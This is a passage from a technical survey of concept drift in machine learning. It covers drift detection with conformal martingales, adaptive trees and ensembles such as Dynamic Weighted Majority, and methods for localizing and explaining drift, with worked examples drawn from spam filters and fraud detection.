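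It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, which determines when to start reweighting and helps explain alarms. If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work, for example because the patients are much older than those in the training data. If only the main one rises, the likely cause is real drift, such as a new infection that is especially severe in children.

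On medical spending data with a harmless change in the inputs, an ordinary conformal martingale raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly WATCH and Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk-tracking method detected real drift in three datasets, with the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%. WATCH's average delays were 116, 190 and 173 examples, against 537, 603 and 803 for risk tracking. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting did not slow detection.

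The guarantee depends on estimating correctly how the inputs have changed, so an alarm may also mean that this estimate is wrong. The main theorem in early versions of the paper lacked the condition that new examples may depend on which examples came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample and corrected the theorem. They report that the experiments are unaffected.

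### Slower alarms and dependent data

Tests that guarantee a limit on false alarms usually take longer to detect real drift. For the filter whose error rate jumps to 30%, the restarted bet with a 5% lifetime limit takes about 110 emails to detect the change, whereas the Page-Hinkley test with the settings used earlier takes about 70. Farran's monitor, which checks whether a model's stated probabilities remain accurate, detected drift about as often as the best alternatives but took substantially longer when the drift affected only part of the input space. Tuning a test, however, requires data known to be free of drift. In *Who Drifted*, a Page-Hinkley test tuned on such data kept false alarms within its limit but missed a subtle drift. A betting test needed no tuning data, raised false alarms in 3% of runs and detected most instances of that drift.

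The guarantees can also fail when examples depend on each other. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead, so the outcomes used to score two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. In a simulation without drift, a conformal martingale with a 5% limit on false alarms raised them in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when the outcomes did not overlap, and in 58 or 59 when they did. On real series such as electricity use and traffic, it raised alarms in all 180 runs.

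Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in the simulation when the scoring rule was fixed, but the monitor then gets new evidence only once every 96 steps. Han and colleagues also found that a model that kept learning from new data adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer revealed the change. The errors of the original, frozen model stayed high, so a monitor that tracked them could still detect the change.

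## Adapting: updating, replacing and combining models

After an alarm, someone has to decide how much of the old model to keep. Gama and colleagues give the example of Stanley, the robot car that won an off-road race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Its vision system represented drivable ground as a set of colour patterns. The system adjusted those patterns when the light changed slowly and replaced them when the car moved from a paved road to an unpaved one.

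### Choices after an alarm

The repair that takes the least work is to correct the model's outputs without changing the model. Suppose frauds rise from 1% to 3% of a bank's card payments, but frauds and honest payments each look the same as before. The odds of fraud for any payment then rise by a factor of $(0.03/0.97)/(0.01/0.99)$, or about 3.1. A payment that the old model gave a 20% chance of being fraud now has a 43% chance.

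If frauds themselves look different, the model needs new training. Some models can keep learning, such as naive Bayes, which stores counts and updates them with each new example. But a spam filter that has counted 500 newsletters from a gym as legitimate needs 500 spam reports before its estimate that the newsletter is spam reaches even 50%.

Retraining from scratch removes the old counts but leaves less data to train on. For the filter that began to fail after 10,000 stable emails, only 156 emails arrived between DDM's warning and its alarm, so a replacement trained on the emails saved in that period starts with very little data. By the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rule with $d = 10$, its statistical error is about 0.25, compared with 0.03 for 10,000 emails. The rule omits constants, but the replacement could easily be worse at first than the failing filter.

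It is therefore safer to run the two models side by side and compare their accuracy. Gama and colleagues describe a scheme in which a stable model learns from a long history and makes the predictions, while a reactive model learns only from a short recent window. The stable model is more accurate when there is no drift. When the reactive model becomes more accurate, the scheme treats this as drift and replaces the stable model.

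### Trees that regrow one branch

Many changes affect only some of the inputs. When spammers adopt the phrase "Facebook support", a filter may still classify all other mail correctly. Naive Bayes and linear models generally have to be completely rebuilt, according to Gama and colleagues, but one part of a decision tree can be replaced on its own.

A decision tree passes each email through a series of tests, such as whether it contains a link, until the email reaches a leaf, which holds the predicted label. Ordinary tree learners go over the whole dataset to choose each test. Domingos and Hulten, in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, introduced the Hoeffding tree, which reads each example once and keeps only counts:

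1. Start with a single leaf. Pass each new example down to a leaf and count how often each feature value occurs there with each label.
2. Use the counts to score how well each feature would separate the labels. A common score is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the label.
3. Turn the leaf into a test on the best feature once its score exceeds the second best by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

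where $n$ is the number of examples seen at the leaf, $R$ is the range of the score and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of choosing the wrong feature. New leaves below the test then start their own counts.

For two classes, $R = 1$. If the best feature leads by 0.1, the leaf needs about 345 examples for $\delta = 0.001$ and only twice as many for $\delta = 0.000001$. If the lead is 0.01, the leaf needs about 69,000 examples for $\delta = 0.000001$. When the lead is this small, it hardly matters which feature the leaf splits on, so VFDT, the practical version, can split anyway once $\varepsilon$ falls below a set limit.

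Domingos and Hulten proved that VFDT's tree closely resembles one built with unlimited data. The expected probability that an example takes different paths through the two trees is at most $\delta/p$, where $p$ is the probability that an example reaching any given level ends at a leaf there. With $\delta = 0.000001$ and $p = 0.01$, this bound is 0.01%. The proof assumes that the stream does not drift. If it does, new leaves reflect recent data but sit below tests chosen using older data, and VFDT never reconsiders those tests. Manapragada (2018) reports that EFDT, a variant that revisits them, had lower error than VFDT on most benchmarks.

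CVFDT, an earlier extension for drifting streams, keeps a fixed window of examples. By default, it checks each node for a better test every 10,000 examples. If it finds one, it grows an alternate subtree on the next 9,000 examples and compares it with the existing branch on 1,000 more. Choosing these numbers requires guessing how fast the stream will drift.

Bifet and Gavaldà, in *Adaptive Parameter-free Learning from Evolving Data Streams*, removed the need to guess a window size. The main version of their Hoeffding Adaptive Tree replaces the counts at each node with copies of ADWIN, their adaptive-window method, so each node keeps its own record of recent data. When a detector at a node finds a change, the tree trains an alternate subtree there alongside the old one, and switches to it once there is good evidence that it is more accurate. A campaign of fake support messages would cause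 one branch to regrow while the rest of the tree kept working.

In one test, Bifet and Gavaldà swapped the two labels at regular intervals on a noise-free stream. With swaps every 100,000 examples, the adaptive tree had an error rate of 13.9%, compared with 28.6% for CVFDT with the best of three window lengths. With swaps every 1,000, the error rates were 35.4% and 49.9%. This test puts CVFDT at a disadvantage because swapping all the labels does not change which feature separates them best, so its check may not trigger a new branch. On a stream with milder changes, the adaptive tree did about as well as CVFDT with the best window for each speed of change, but took about four times as long to run.

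### Models from successive blocks

An ensemble can keep both the old model and the new one and change the weight each gets. *A Survey on Ensemble Learning for Data Stream Classification* (Gomes, Barddal and colleagues, 2017) classifies over 60 ensemble methods by how they combine votes, make their members differ and update.

SEA, the Streaming Ensemble Algorithm, trains one decision tree on each block of data. Once the ensemble is full, a new tree can replace one that performs worse on the latest block. All trees have equal votes, so SEA adapts slowly to an abrupt change. If all nine trees in an ensemble are out of date, five must be replaced before trees trained on the new concept have a majority. With blocks of 500 emails, that takes 2,500 emails.

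AWE, the Accuracy-Weighted Ensemble, also trains a model on each block but weights its vote by

$$w_i = \text{MSE}_r - \text{MSE}_i.$$

$\text{MSE}_i$ is the average of $(1-q)^2$ over the latest block, where $q$ is the probability that model $i$ gave to the correct label. $\text{MSE}_r$ is the same quantity for random guessing, which is 0.25 for two equally common classes. A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a weight of $0.25 - 0.01 = 0.24$. At 0.7, the weight is 0.16. For an outdated model that gives only 0.4, the weight is $0.25 - 0.36 = -0.11$, so the model is worse than guessing and should have no vote.

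One good block is therefore enough for a new model to outweigh many old ones. But each AWE model trains only on its own block, so small blocks produce weak models and large blocks delay the response to drift. The Accuracy Updated Ensemble (AUE) reduces this tradeoff by using models that can keep training on later blocks.

Learn++.NSE weights each model's vote by all its errors so far, with recent errors counting more. Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, designed it to make no assumptions about the type or speed of drift. For each batch, it converts a model's error rate $e$ into $b = e/(1-e)$, capping $e$ at 50%. It then takes a weighted average $\bar{b}$ over the batches and gives the model's vote a weight of $\ln(1/\bar{b})$.

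Suppose the last three batches have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from oldest to newest. Model A suits an old concept that has just returned, so its error rates are 50%, 50% and 10%. Model B suits the concept that has just ended, so its error rates are 10%, 10% and 50%. A's weighted average is $0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6/9 = 0.47$, which gives it a vote of 0.76, while B's vote is 0.44. If each model's latest error rate stays the same in the next batch, A's vote rises to 1.61 and B's falls to 0.09.

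### Dynamic Weighted Majority

Methods that work in blocks cannot respond until a block is complete. Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, describe an ensemble that can change its weights after every example:

1. Each model votes with its current weight, and the label with the most weight wins.
2. When the true label arrives, multiply the weight of every model that was wrong by $\beta$, typically 0.5.
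3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is 1, and delete any model whose weight is below a threshold such as 0.01.
4. If the ensemble as a whole was wrong, add a new model with a weight of 1.
5. Train every model on the example.

The published pseudocode reduces the weights before it counts the votes, which would require knowing the label in advance. A working filter has to count the votes first, as this one does.

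Suppose a spam filter contains model A, which has learned from thousands of emails, and model B, which was added recently. Five newsletters arrive from the gym. The user wants the first but reports the other four as spam. One report changes B's prediction because B has trained on so few newsletters, whereas A has trained on hundreds.

| Email | Correct label | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer | Weight for legitimate | Weight for spam | Result | New weights (A, B, C) |
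|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate | – | 1.5 | 0 | Right | 1, 0.5, – |
| 2 | Spam | Legitimate | Legitimate | – | 1.5 | 0 | Wrong | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| 3 | Spam | Legitimate | Spam | Spam | 1 | 1.5 | Right | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 4 | Spam | Legitimate | Spam | Spam | 0.5 | 1.5 | Right | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| 5 | Spam | Legitimate | Spam | Spam | 0.25 | 1.5 | Right | 0.125, 0.5, 1 |

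Both models misclassify the second email, so the filter halves both weights, and rescaling then restores them. Because of the mistake, the filter also adds model C and trains it on that email immediately. From then on, B and C outvote A. If A kept making the same mistake, its weight would fall below 0.01 after the ninth email and the filter would delete it.

The example also shows that a new model can have too much weight. By the end, C has been trained on four emails, all spam, so it may label everything spam. If the next email is a notice from work and A and B classify it correctly, C still outvotes them by 1 to 0.625. Kolter and Maloof found that the ensemble needs to change less often on large or noisy problems, so they let the user restrict changes in weights and membership to every $p$-th example while training continues. Their related algorithm AddExp gives a new model only a set fraction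 of the ensemble's total weight. With a fraction of 0.1, C would have started at 0.15 instead of 1. AddExp also has a proven limit on its number of mistakes, which Dynamic Weighted Majority lacks.

Kolter and Maloof tested Dynamic Weighted Majority with naive Bayes on the three STAGGER concepts and compared it to a naive Bayes model that they restarted exactly when the concept changed. Dynamic Weighted Majority learned each new concept more slowly, but by the end of each concept it was almost as accurate.

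### Bagging and forests with detectors

Bagging makes models differ by training them on different random samples of the same data. When a new example arrives in a stream, the algorithm draws a number for each model from a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$ and trains that model on the example that many times. With $\lambda = 1$, each model skips about 37% of examples, uses another 37% once and repeats the rest.

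In *Leveraging bagging for evolving data streams*, Bifet, Holmes and Pfahringer (2010) proposed a version of online bagging that adds more randomness to the inputs and outputs. It uses $\lambda = 6$ by default, so a model skips only 0.25% of examples. The number of times a model trains on each example has a standard deviation of 2.4 instead of 1, but it varies less relative to its average, so much of the benefit may come from heavier training. Hoeffding trees that count six repeats as six observations also split after about a sixth as many real examples, on weaker evidence than $\delta$ implies. According to the documentation of scikit-multiflow, a library for data streams, leveraging bagging runs one ADWIN per model and resets the worst model whenever it detects drift.

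A model that has just been reset votes before it has learned anything. Adaptive Random Forest avoids this by giving the new model some training before it replaces the old one. The forest consists of Hoeffding trees that differboth in their resampled data and in the features they can use. With 100 features, for example, each new leaf might be given a random 11 to split on. Every tree has a drift detector with two thresholds. When the evidence of drift passes the lower threshold, the detector issues a warning and the forest starts training a background tree that does not vote. If the evidence passes the higher threshold, the background tree replaces the original. The forest weights each tree's vote by its accuracy since it began.

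Ensembles like this are hard to classify as active or passive. Khan and Sadaoui list Adaptive Random Forest as passive, although each of its trees has a drift detector. They list Dynamic Weighted Majority as active, although it responds only to prediction mistakes.

### Diversity just after a change

Gama and colleagues report a study by Minku and others that compared ensembles with more and less diverse members. Before a drift, the less diverse ensembles made fewer errors. Shortly after it, the more diverse ones did better, whatever the type of drift, and later on diversity mattered less.

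One reason is that reweighting can help only if some member already suits the new concept. Suppose each of ten models has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is still 20% if the models are effectively identical, but $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, if they are independent. Another reason is that lowering $\lambda$, a common way to increase diversity, also reduces training on the old concept. STAGGER, too, recovered faster when it had less training before a change.

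The DDD method maintains both kinds of ensemble. It predicts with the less diverse one while the stream is stable and can use the more diverse one after a drift. Diversity is not useful in itself, because models can differ simply by being bad in different ways. Gomes and colleagues note that increasing diversity does not guarantee better accuracy in practice.

### When an old concept returns

Learn++.NSE keeps every model because a deleted one can't be reused if its concept returns. *Incremental Learning of Variable Rate Concept Drift* (2009) says this preserves earlier knowledge when concepts recur. The drawback is that the ensemble gains a model with every batch.

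Kolter and Maloof describe theoretical results on how much storing models can reduce loss. A learner with $n$ fixed models can do almost as well as the best model for each successive concept, with an extra loss of about $\log n$ per concept. If the best models always come from a smaller group of $m$, the extra loss per concept falls to about $\log m$, plus a one-time loss of $\log\binom{n}{m}$ for finding the group. With 1,000 models and 5 recurring concepts, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the extra loss per concept falls from 6.9 to 1.6. The one-time loss is about 30, so the total extra loss is lower from the sixth concept onwards.

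These learners still need labels to find the right model. Gama and colleagues describe a framework that also learns to recognize from unlabelled inputs which stored model applies. This could work for a user who alternates between English and Portuguese mail, but it would fail for the retired user whose labels flipped while the mail stayed the same.

Relearning a concept can work better than retrieving an old description of it. Widmer's MetaL(B) looks for features that indicate the context, such as the season when judging whether the weather is warm, and then learns from the relevant recent examples. According to Kolter and Maloof, MetaL(B) often did better than FLORA4, which retrieves old descriptions, even though MetaL(B) had to relearn each concept.

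### Neural networks and forgetting

The usual passive method for a neural network is to keep adjusting its weights on each new batch. This makes forgetting harder to control than in a nearest-neighbour classifier. Suppose the user of an email filter spends a year abroad and receives invoices in the local language that are mostly scams. Training raises the weights that link invoices to scams, and those weights also affect how the network classifies English mail. When the user comes home, the filter may reject genuine English invoices, even though nothing in the year's data showed that English invoices had become scams.

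A network has to be stable enough to resist noise and flexible enough to learn, which Gama and colleagues describe as the stability-plasticity dilemma. In the extreme case, called *catastrophic forgetting*, new training erases the old patterns completely. One remedy is to mix stored examples into each new batch, but the designer must then decide which old examples are still valid. Another is to add capacity. Khan and Sadaoui describe a network that gains a small sub-network for each block of data and, to limit its growth, keeps only the sub-networks most relevant to the new distribution.

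A related compromise for large pretrained models is to freeze most of the network and train a small addition. Low-rank adaptation, for example, keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while two narrow matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, so an operator can store a separate addition for each recurring concept. An active addition can still change the model's answers on old inputs, and repeated training can overwrite what the addition learned earlier.

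### Following the newest labels

Every method described here that learns from labels treats recent labels as the best guide to the present. This assumption fails when labels are noisy or an old concept returns, and also when the newest labels are consistently wrong.

Kolter and Maloof informally define concept drift as a change from one set of "legitimate class labels" to another, but their algorithm never tests whether a label is legitimate. If the four spam reports in the example had come from a colleague who borrowed the user's account and disliked gyms, every number in the table would be the same. The filter would cut the weight of A, the only model that still matched the user's wishes, and eventually delete it, and better detection would only make this happen sooner.

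The mistake can also go unnoticed, because an owner who never opens the junk folder will not see or correct it. Stored models make recovery possible, but if the newest labels also determine which stored model is used, someone outside this feedback loop has to decide that the older labels were right. That decision matters more when the labels are people's judgements of harm or consent.

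## Finding where drift occurred and what changed

A drift alarm shows only that something changed. Someone deciding which old emails a spam filter should discard, or whether to trust its newest labels, also needs to know which emails the change affected and how they differ from earlier ones. *Drift localization* is the search for the affected examples or regions. Hinder and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that localization can let a learner discard only the outdated examples and keep the rest.

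### When a single email is drifting

A particular email usually arrives only once, so nobody can compare how common it was before and after a change. Localization methods instead estimate when emails like it tend to arrive. A point $x$ is drifting if

$$P(T \mid X = x) \neq P(T),$$

where $T$ is the time at which an example arrives. This applies the definition of drift as dependence between data and time to one point.

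The campaign raised the frequency of "Facebook support" from 2.5 to 10 per 1,000 emails. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of emails from before and after the campaign began. Of the emails with the phrase, $10/(2.5+10)$, or 80%, arrived after it began, compared with 50% of all emails, so the emails with the phrase are drifting.

Strictly speaking, the rest of the mail is drifting too. Probabilities add up to 1, so when one kind of email becomes more common, the others must lose some of their share. That share fell from 99.75% to 99%, so 49.8% of the other emails arrived after the campaign began. Reliably distinguishing that from 50% would take more than half a million emails. It is therefore more useful to score how strongly each email is drifting than to label it as drifting or not.

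### Finding emails to compare

The kdq-tree, one of the oldest localization methods, divides the input space into boxes. It halves the range of the first feature, then the second, and so on, until the boxes contain too few examples to divide further. It then compares the numbers of old and new examples in each box and reports the boxes where the difference exceeds a threshold. The method always cuts a range in the middle, regardless of where the drift is. With many features, it runs out of data before it reaches most of them. If each box needs about 30 examples, 500 evenly spread examples allow only four rounds of halving, so the tree never uses a fifth feature.

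LDD-DIS instead compares the numbers of new and old emails among each email's nearest neighbours. If 35 of an email's 50 neighbours are new and 15 are old, its local drift degree is $35/15 - 1 = 1.33$. With no drift and equal numbers of old and new emails overall, the degree should be close to 0, and 35 or more of the neighbours would be new only about 0.3% of the time. However, irrelevant features also affect which emails count as neighbours.

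Model-based localization trains a classifier to predict whether an email is old or new, as D3 does, but uses each prediction separately instead of the classifier's overall performance. If the classifier gives an email a probability $h$ of being new, and old and new emails are equally common, the email's score is

$$1 + h\log_2 h + (1-h)\log_2(1-h).$$

The score is 0 for $h = 0.5$, 0.28 for $h = 0.8$, and 1 when the classifier is certain. The classifier must not have trained on the email it is scoring, because a flexible model can memorize which emails were new.

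Hinder and colleagues compared these approaches on the shifting square from their detection experiments, again with irrelevant features added. They gave every method the time of the change and measured its performance by AUC, here the probability that a random drifting point scores higher than a random unaffected one. The kdq-trees did barely better than chance, and LDD-DIS seldom reached 0.6. A random forest that predicted time did best, but its performance fell sharply when they rotated the data so that the drift no longer lined up with single features.

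All of these methods need a date that separates old from new. Drift segmentation can work without one by grouping emails whose arrival times follow the same pattern. One version trains a model to predict an email's arrival time $t$ and its powers, such as $t^2$. Suppose $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over a year, and one kind of email arrives evenly all year while another arrives only on the first and last days, in equal numbers. Both kinds have an average $t$ of 0.5, but the average of $t^2$ is 0.33 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the model's predictions of $t^2$ can separate them.

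### Good groups leave less data for testing

Methods that group emails without using their dates often mix emails affected by drift with unaffected ones. A decision tree trained to predict an email's date forms better groups, but testing those groups for drift requires emails that weren't used to train the tree. The tree places its boundaries where old and new training emails differ, and some of those differences are due to chance.

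Suppose a tree divides 500 emails into 16 groups of equal size, and 75% of the emails in one group are new. If half the emails are used to train the tree, only about 16 are left to test each group. This group would typically have 12 new emails and 4 old ones in the test, and chance produces a split at least that uneven 7.7% of the time. If all 500 emails were available for testing, the group would have about 32, and the figure would be 0.7%. Even 0.7% would not be significant after correcting for 16 tests, which lowers a 5% threshold to 0.3%.

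Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, avoid separate tests for each group. For 500 emails, their method works as follows:

1. Draw 500 emails at random, allowing repeats, and train a model on them to predict whether an email is old or new. This leaves out about 37% of the emails.
2. For each left-out email, take the model's probability that it is old and rank it among the probabilities for the other left-out emails that really are old. This gives a p-value for "old". Do the same for "new".
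3. Keep the smaller p-value. A small one means that the model can practically rule out one of the two periods.
4. Repeat with new random draws and take the median p-value for each email.

The p-value for a period $c$ is

$$p_c(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{other left-out emails from } c \text{ that score no higher than } x\}}{1 + \#\{\text{other left-out emails from } c\}}.$$

Suppose the model gives an email a 5% chance of being old. If only 1 of the 99 other left-out old emails has a probability of 5% or less, the p-value for "old" is $(1+1)/(1+99) = 0.02$.

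The left-out emails are only used to calibrate one number per period, so a fairly small set is enough and most of the data can train the model. The model also doesn't have to form groups, so it can be a neural network. But each round takes the smaller of two p-values, so even with no drift, about 10% of emails would get a value below 0.05 in a single round.

### Clothes, photographs and fish heads

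Hinder and colleagues first tested the conformal method on small pictures of clothes and on a set of photographs. In each run, they chose one class of image to appear only before the change, one only after it, and one throughout. They used 60 images from before the change and 60 from after it, and 10 of the 120 were drifting. With a neural network as its model, the conformal method did better than every older method on both datasets. With decision trees, it did comparatively poorly on the clothes.

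They also built a harder test from photographs of ten kinds of things, including churches, golf balls and tench (a fish). The only drift was that the tench faced one way before the change and the other way after it. No method did better than chance on smaller samples, so they used 250 images from each period. Of these 500 images, 98 were drifting.

Here, the conformal method did best with decision trees, while its neural network version did worse than an older tree-based method. The best model therefore depends on the data and is hard to choose in advance. The photographs had first passed through a pretrained vision network, and a linear boundary could separate the affected fish from everything else in that network's output. Even so, the methods needed hundreds of examples to find this difference.

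With enough repetitions, the decision trees reached a median AUC of about 0.90. If the scores of affected and unaffected images followed normal distributions with equal spread, the 98 highest-scoring images would include about 65 of the 98 affected ones. That would help someone looking for examples to inspect, but automatically deleting all 98 would also remove about 33 still-valid images. The tests measured only how well the scores ranked images, so they don't show how many unaffected images a fixed p-value threshold would flag.

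### Which categories changed

Localization is easier when the inputs fall into a few fixed categories, because an analyst can compare the counts directly. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, starts from the G-test, a standard test of whether two samples have the same proportions, and calculates how much each category contributes to the result. For samples of equal size, the contribution of category $j$ is

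$$g_j = O_j \ln\frac{O_j}{E_j} + N_j \ln\frac{N_j}{E_j},$$

where $O_j$ and $N_j$ are the old and new counts and $E_j$ is their average. One of Ba's examples is a bank's chatbot that receives 5,000 requests a week.

| Request | Last week | This week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check balance | 1,250 | 1,650 | 61% |
| Block card | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0% |
| Transfer | 1,000 | 900 | 6% |
| Billing | 900 | 750 | 15% |
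| Other | 750 | 600 | 18% |

Ba's default rule reports every category with a share above 40%, twice the share each would have if all five contributed equally, so it reports only balance requests. The direction of change has to come from the counts. Ba suggests reading it from the sign of a category's contribution, but in a comparison of two samples no contribution can be negative, even if the category shrank.

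In a simulation where two of five categories drifted, the rule selected exactly those two in 61% of runs with 500 examples per sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000. In another of Ba's simulations, the G-test detected a drift of the same overall size in 99.9% of runs with 1,000 examples per sample. Localization therefore seems to need considerably more data than detection. The exact percentages are doubtful, though. Ba also reports that the rule selected 2.4 categories on average with 500 examples, which is impossible because at most two shares can exceed 40%.

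### Spending labels on suspect regions

Finding a region where the correct answers changed but the inputs did not requires labels, and labeling randomly chosen inputs is an inefficient way to search. If the drift affects 1% of inputs, a random batch of 20 misses the region 82% of the time.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) presents PASS, a method that uses part of each batch of labels in places where the model has made large errors. PASS picks a past example with probability proportional to its squared error, then requests a label for a new point nearby. If four past examples had errors of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it would pick the first 75% of the time.

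The remaining labels go to parts of the input space that have had none for a long time. PASS divides the space into a grid, proposes cells at random, and is more likely to accept a cell the longer it has gone without a label. An EWMA chart then tracks the errors, for example through their variance, which rises when large errors from a drifting region mix with small ones from elsewhere.

In simulations with a sudden shift in 1% of the input space, PASS shortened the detection delay by an average of 38.6% compared with random sampling. Concentrating labels on suspect areas helped most when the drift was weak or confined to a small region. On a test function with five inputs and a shift equal to the standard deviation of the noise, allocating 80% rather than 20% of the labels to suspect areas cut the delay by 37%.

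The noise in these simulations was equally strong everywhere. In real data, unusually noisy labels would also draw PASS to a region where nothing had changed. Covering the rest of the space can also be slow. For a test function with eight inputs, the grid had 65,536 cells, so visiting each cell once with ten exploratory labels per batch would take more than 6,500 batches. PASS also needs labels at the specific points it selects. This suits an experiment in which someone can set the inputs, but a spam filter would have to use the closest real email.

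### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

An analyst sometimes needs a description of how the data changed, as well as a list of which examples were affected. If a sensor wears out, for example, it may distort every reading. A list of affected readings would then include all of them without showing how they changed.

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, measure the magnitude of drift between times $t$ and $u$ by the total variation distance,

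$$\sigma_{t,u}(Z) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z} \left| P_t(z) - P_u(z) \right|,$$

where $Z$ is any set of features, with or without the label. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no values in common. If a user's mail goes from 20% to 70% Portuguese and the rest is English, the magnitude is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5$.

Magnitude compares only the two endpoints. In earlier work, Webb and others also proposed measuring a drift's duration, its rate, and its path length, the total distance the distribution travels. Suppose the Portuguese share steadily rises from 20% in January to 70% in June and falls back to 20% by November. The magnitude from January to November is 0, but the path length is 1, the duration is ten months, and the rate is 0.1 per month.

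Path length is difficult to estimate because random differences between samples add up. If half of a user's mail is always Portuguese, the Portuguese share will still differ by 5.6 percentage points on average between two samples of 100 emails. Comparing each week's sample with the next for a year would give a path length of about 2.9 even if there were no drift.

Magnitude has a similar problem when there are many features. Webb and colleagues prove that adding features never reduces it. Suppose independent features each go from appearing in 50% of emails to 60%. The magnitude is 0.10 for one feature, 0.26 for ten, about 0.69 for 100 and over 0.99 for 1,000. With enough features, small changes in each can bring the magnitude close to its maximum, so it no longer distinguishes a large change from many small ones.

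### Drift maps

Webb and colleagues therefore calculate the magnitude of drift separately for single features and for small combinations of features, then plot the results as heat maps or as lines over time. They call these plots *drift maps*.

Measuring pairs of features can reveal changes that don't show up in single features. In the earlier example, where invoices and links stopped appearing in the same emails, the drift magnitude is 0 for each feature alone and 1 for the pair. Webb and colleagues found a milder real case in satellite images of French farmland from May and November. A vegetation index and a water index each drifted relatively little alone but a lot when combined with most other measurements.

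Separate maps for each crop made the pattern easier to interpret. The indices changed substantially for wheat fields, which had a full crop in May and none in November. Maize grows and is harvested between those dates, so maize fields looked like bare soil both times. The land-use labels were fixed for the year, so the drift magnitude for the labels alone was 0, but the relation between a field's appearance and its label drifted by 0.48. A classifier trained on May images would therefore be unreliable in November.

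The drift found also depends on the length of the periods compared. In a dataset of airline flights, the mix of flights changed a lot from day to day, mainly in departure time. Yet the first two weeks hardly differed, because the daily changes followed a weekly cycle. Larger differences between weeks appeared later, mostly in the airports and flight lengths.

Maps become impractical when there are many features. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs to inspect, and none of them would show a change that appears only in combinations of three features.

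### Explaining a model that predicts time

A model that predicts when an example arrived can use many features together. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) trains such a model and then applies standard methods for explaining its predictions. If the model distinguishes old emails from new ones by a particular feature, that feature is part of what changed.

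One of these methods is permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. In the example with invoices and links, a suitable model predicts the period perfectly by checking whether an email has exactly one of the two features. Shuffling either feature reduces its accuracy from 100% to 50%, so each has an importance of 50 points. Permutation importance therefore detects a change in how two features combine, provided the model has learned it. However, it gives only an overall figure for each feature and does not explain the prediction for any particular email.

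Other methods work on single examples. A saliency map shows which features would change the prediction most if they changed slightly. LIME takes the complex model's predictions for similar inputs and fits a simple model to them that is easier for a person to read. Both methods can pick up local quirks of the model that are unrelated to the drift.

A counterfactual is a modified example for which the model gives a different answer. For an old email about a parcel, it might be the same email with "Facebook support" in place of the courier's name, which the model would classify as new. This shows how emails changed as well as which features were involved. However, counterfactuals take a lot of computation, work well only for abrupt drift, and may be unrealistic. For example, an odd combination of words might change the model's answer even though it resembles no real email.

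Importance scores are also hard to interpret when features are correlated. Suppose no email contained "Facebook support" before a change and every email contains it afterwards. If a model that tells the old emails from the new ones uses only this phrase, shuffling it reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, so its importance is 50 points. Now suppose a forged link always accompanies the phrase, and the model weights the two equally and guesses when they disagree. Shuffling the phrase makes them disagree for half of the emails, and the model gets half of those right, so accuracy falls only to 75%. The phrase and the link each receive 25 points, although each changed as completely as the phrase did in the first case.

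A decision tree might use only the phrase, and the link would then receive no importance. A low score therefore does not show that a feature stayed the same. Comparing each feature separately, as a drift map does, would reveal that both had changed.

### Groups that swap labels

Models that predict time from the inputs alone explain changes in $P(X)$. Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, instead explain how the classifier changes when it adapts to drift. They divide the inputs into groups of similar examples. For each group, they find one change to the inputs that reverses the classifier's answer for most members. For a group of rejected newsletters, that change might be to remove all the links. After retraining the classifier, they repeat the procedure and compare the new groups and changes with the old ones.

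The test used artificial data with two classes, each containing several groups of points. In one case, two groups swapped labels but no points moved. Similarly, a user who rejected all newsletters and kept all notices might start keeping shop newsletters and rejecting work notices, while treating other mail as before.

The average position of each class moved a long way, which could suggest that the data had shifted. The old and retrained classifiers disagreed on about half of all points, and on every point in the two swapped groups. This showed where the change was, but not what kind. The groups' centres had stayed in the same places but exchanged classes, which made the kind of change clearer. The changes needed to reverse the classifier's answers also pointed in very different directions.

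Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that the explanation shows this drift to be relabelling, not movement of the data. Comparing the inputs without their labels would have been a simpler check that also helped, by showing that their distribution had not changed. But neither method can rule out that the two groups swapped places and kept their labels. If work notices began to look exactly like shop newsletters and the newsletters like the notices, the data would be the same as under relabelling. Only information from outside the data, such as who sent each email, could distinguish the two cases.

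In another of their cases, a group of points disappeared. The old and retrained classifiers still agreed on almost all the data, so comparing their predictions didn't reveal the change, but it showed in the method's list of groups, which was one shorter. All the tests used data with well-separated groups, and Stępka and Stefanowski expect the method to work less well on data without such groups.

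### A description of the change is not its cause

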